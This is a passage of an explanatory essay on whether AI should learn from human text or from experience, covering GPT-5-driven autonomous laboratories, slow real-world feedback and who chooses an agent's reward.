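Karpathy defends training on human text by arguing that animals don't learn everything from experience, although Sutton often cites them as proof that experience is enough. A newborn zebra runs within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution has already prepared its brain. Developers can't repeat evolution, but they can train a network on internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the result as less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect copy of what people have written. He considers this a legitimate path to useful AI and thinks further training could make the models more like animals.

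Without this preparation, exploring may be impractical. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview by Patel, Karpathy recalls working at OpenAI on an early agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate websites. It almost never got a reward by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start from a language model.

Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with 20 options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that has learned enough from text to choose correctly half the time succeeds about once in a thousand. If each attempt takes a second, the second agent needs less than 20 minutes on average to succeed, while the first needs over 300,000 years.

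Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, an analogy borrowed from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels are limited, but people could hardly have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without them. Patel expects that a method that needs no human text will probably do better one day, as AlphaZero did, but the first very capable systems need not come from such a method.

The two sides disagree less than Sutton's phrase "a big mistake" suggests. In the podcast, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed had no objection to training on text first. They object that developers stop changing most models' parameters after release. Cursor's models are exceptions, as Javed acknowledged, but Cursor needs data from many users for each update. A model that trains on one new example at a time tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called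 catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton considers this problem "totally curable". The proposed method adjusts each parameter at its own speed, so that most stay nearly fixed, and keeps adding new random units to the network. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply it to an existing language model, because a model has to learn the right speeds from the start. It is not yet known whether the method would work at the scale of the largest models.

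### Laboratories run by language models

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers have built such laboratories for years, and language models can now help by reading the literature, explaining surprising results and suggesting new ideas.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper ways of making protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture produces. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each, and the robots made four copies of every recipe.

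Over six rounds in six months, the robots tested 29,527 recipes. The best one produced protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The comparison uses the published figures for the old recipe, not a new test in the same laboratory.

GPT-5's experiments account for only part of this improvement. Results jumped in the fourth round, but just before it the staff had changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the record recipe. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed. But GPT-5 had proposed several of the record recipe's important ingredients before it received the paper.

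People also chose the goal, wrote the robots' instructions, bought the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and fixed problems with dispensing liquids. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Even so, two of the 480 plates were flawed. In one, a unit conversion error left GPT-5's mixtures with little besides two sugars, and they produced no protein.

In the first three rounds, another model played a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the robots tested them. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, which supports Silver and Sutton's view of ratings. But the judge was a model, and human experts might have predicted the results better.

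Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used GPT-5 to search for battery materials at Berkeley. They were looking for compounds that conduct lithium ions well and have a crystal structure called spinel. In 53 days, the laboratory made 352 samples. GPT-5 agents designed 263 of them and people designed the rest. People also sealed samples by hand before the X-ray measurements.

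The number of samples that met both criteria rose from one of the agents' first 75 (1.33%) to four of their last 75 (5.33%). If the true success rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

The agents' reasoning is better evidence that they learned from the experiments. An iron compound conducted more than twice as well when it contained indium and less lithium. To find out whether the indium was responsible, an agent designed a version with no indium but the same shortage of lithium. That version conducted nearly four times as well as the original. Another agent tried the same change on a manganese compound, and its conductivity rose about 31-fold. Other researchers had already published a similar manganese compound, so this was partly a rediscovery.

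Fei and colleagues also had a model classify the claims in the agents' explanations. About a fifth of the claims relied on outside literature, and this share fell as the laboratory produced more data. So experiments replaced some of the written knowledge the agents used, but the agents could not have interpreted the measurements without what they had learned from text.

*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project of 18 experiments on thin films of a battery material. The AI agent tested conditions that it expected to fail as well as those it expected to succeed. It found that the films crystallised abruptly above a certain temperature and grew best between 650 and 690 °C. If it had tried only promising conditions, it might never have found where its explanation failed.

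Other reports mainly show how much of the work machines can do. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) describes a biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that coordinated more than 20 types of instrument over more than 11,000 steps, though the number of steps a laboratory completes does not measure what it discovers. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that the robot scientist Eve, in Sweden, now uses language models to find open questions about baker's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results.

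Automating an experiment does not guarantee that the software interprets the result correctly. A-Lab, an earlier project at Berkeley, made 36 of the 57 new compounds it attempted, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that its researchers published a correction in January 2026, revising their claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out.

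Maintenance also takes human work, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. At Ginkgo, the robots did not learn new movements. Experience may be hardest to replace in movement, because people can't fully describe movement in words. Javed pointed out that a person who exactly copied the motions of someone else's mouth would produce a different sound, since no two mouths are the same. Similarly, a robot has to find out how its own motors respond.

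In both GPT-5 laboratories, the model received the results in its input. It could use them to plan the next round, but they did not change its parameters. A later model can be trained on the better recipes only if its developer has the data or the researchers publish it. Automated laboratories can add to public knowledge, but a company can keep their results to itself, as it can with users' chats.

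### How quickly the world answers

A program's tests may take seconds, but an experiment that lasts a week can be run only 52 times in a row each year. A better model can choose a more informative experiment, but it can't make a crystal grow or a disease develop much faster. The table shows how many rounds would be possible if each began as soon as the last one ended. The times for the program, the drug trial and the school reform are illustrative.

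| What is tested | Wait for a result | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program | 10 seconds | about 3 million a year |
| Ginkgo's protein recipes | 20 hours | 438 a year |
| Berkeley's battery materials | 21 hours of heating | 417 a year |
| A week-long experiment | 7 days | 52 a year |
| A drug's long-term safety | 3 years | one every 3 years |
| A school reform's effect on adult earnings | 20 years | one every 20 years |

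Real laboratories are slower than this. Ginkgo's reactions took less than a day, but the six rounds took six months, because each round involved dozens of plates and people kept improving the procedure.

Running experiments at the same time can reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose a film crystallises only above some temperature, and there are 64 possible positions for this threshold. An agent that runs one test at a time can halve the range in each round, so it needs six rounds and six tests. With seven tests at once, it can divide the range by eight in each round and finish in two rounds, using 14 tests. With 63 tests at once, it needs one round. Running tests together takes more tests in total, and it doesn't help when an experiment can't be planned until the previous result is known. For example, a chemist can't plan how to purify a compound before knowing which compound has formed.

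Learning from a single score is also wasteful when feedback is slow. Patel notes that a model trained on success or failure gets about one bit of information from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. That is tolerable when a computer can repeat the attempt a million times, but if an attempt takes a week in a laboratory, the model also needs to learn from everything else the instruments recorded.

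Mistakes can cause damage as well as delay. Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered whether an AI could learn to steer the proton beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A single error could send protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver, who was on the same panel, recommended learning by trial and error only where small mistakes can teach an AI to avoid big ones.

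*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. For example, a drug that works in cells may fail in patients, and one that helps most patients may harm a few. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time such tests take may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. This effect would be weak for software, because an AI can test many of its software ideas entirely on a computer.

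Long-term policy is even harder to test. A government that reforms its schools can't see how the same children would have done without the reform. It can try the reform in some randomly chosen districts first, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't shorten the wait for results. Test scores are available sooner than adult earnings, but a reform could raise one and not the other.

Nobody can run an experiment on the past, so archaeologists can't rerun Tasmania's history to find out why people there stopped making bone tools. They can dig for new evidence, and an AI could help by suggesting where to dig or reading uncatalogued archives. But if the people who knew the reason left no trace of it, searching won't recover it.

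Measurements can inform questions of value but can't settle them. A trial can show how often a dose of acetaminophen relieves pain and how often it damages the liver, but not how much pain relief would justify a given risk of liver damage.

### Who decides what counts as success?

An AI agent can learn from measurements of the world, but somebody has to choose which measurements become its reward. Silver and Sutton list dozens of candidates, including profit, exam results, heart rate, energy consumption and likes. They propose that a user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network turn it into a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent then learns to increase that reward. If the user is dissatisfied with the results, their feedback adjusts how the network combines the measurements.

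A measurement can be accurate and still be a poor stand-in for the goal. Some heart drugs lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter. In the Berkeley laboratory, one of the best conductivity readings came from a sample that contained 15% to 30% of another material, which probably accounted for much of the conductivity. An agent rewarded for conductivity alone would have counted this as a success. Fei and colleagues had also asked for a spinel structure, so the agents treated the impurity as a problem and tried to remove it, but they never managed that without losing the high conductivity.

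Ginkgo's goal had a similar gap. When the researchers used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the reliance on a single protein as a limitation. The cheapest recipe also made about ten times as much protein per litre in small tubes as in the plates that the robots used for most tests, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen. People therefore retested the most promising recipes in tubes by hand.

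Searching harder can widen the gap between a measurement and the goal. Suppose each recipe's measured quality is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. For the recipe with the highest measurement, the share of its apparent advantage over the average recipe that is real will on average be

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If true quality and measurement error have equal variances, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Among 1,000 recipes, the winner would appear to be about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality better than average, but would really be about 2.3 better. Averaging four independent measurements of each recipe cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so 80% of the apparent advantage is real. But averaging reduces only random errors. If an impurity raises the conductivity of a sample,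 measuring that sample four times gives the same misleadingly high reading. The agent then needs a different test, such as an X-ray measurement of the crystal structure.

Silver and Sutton expect people to notice a bad reward and correct it step by step, much as organisations change a target when employees start to game it. This is plausible when the harm is visible, quick and reversible. Someone whose fitness assistant leaves them exhausted can complain the same week, but if it recommends a diet that damages their kidneys over ten years, their satisfaction won't reflect the harm until it is done. Slow feedback therefore delays corrections to both the reward and the agent's behaviour.

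Sometimes no better instrument would help, because the goal itself involves a choice. An agent that recommends acetaminophen doses could receive the reward

pain relief − k × liver damage

where k says how much worse it is to damage the liver than to leave pain untreated. Trials can measure relief and damage more and more precisely, but they can't measure k. A survey can find out which value patients would choose, and patients may change their minds once they have lived with the consequences. In both cases, the agent gets k from people.
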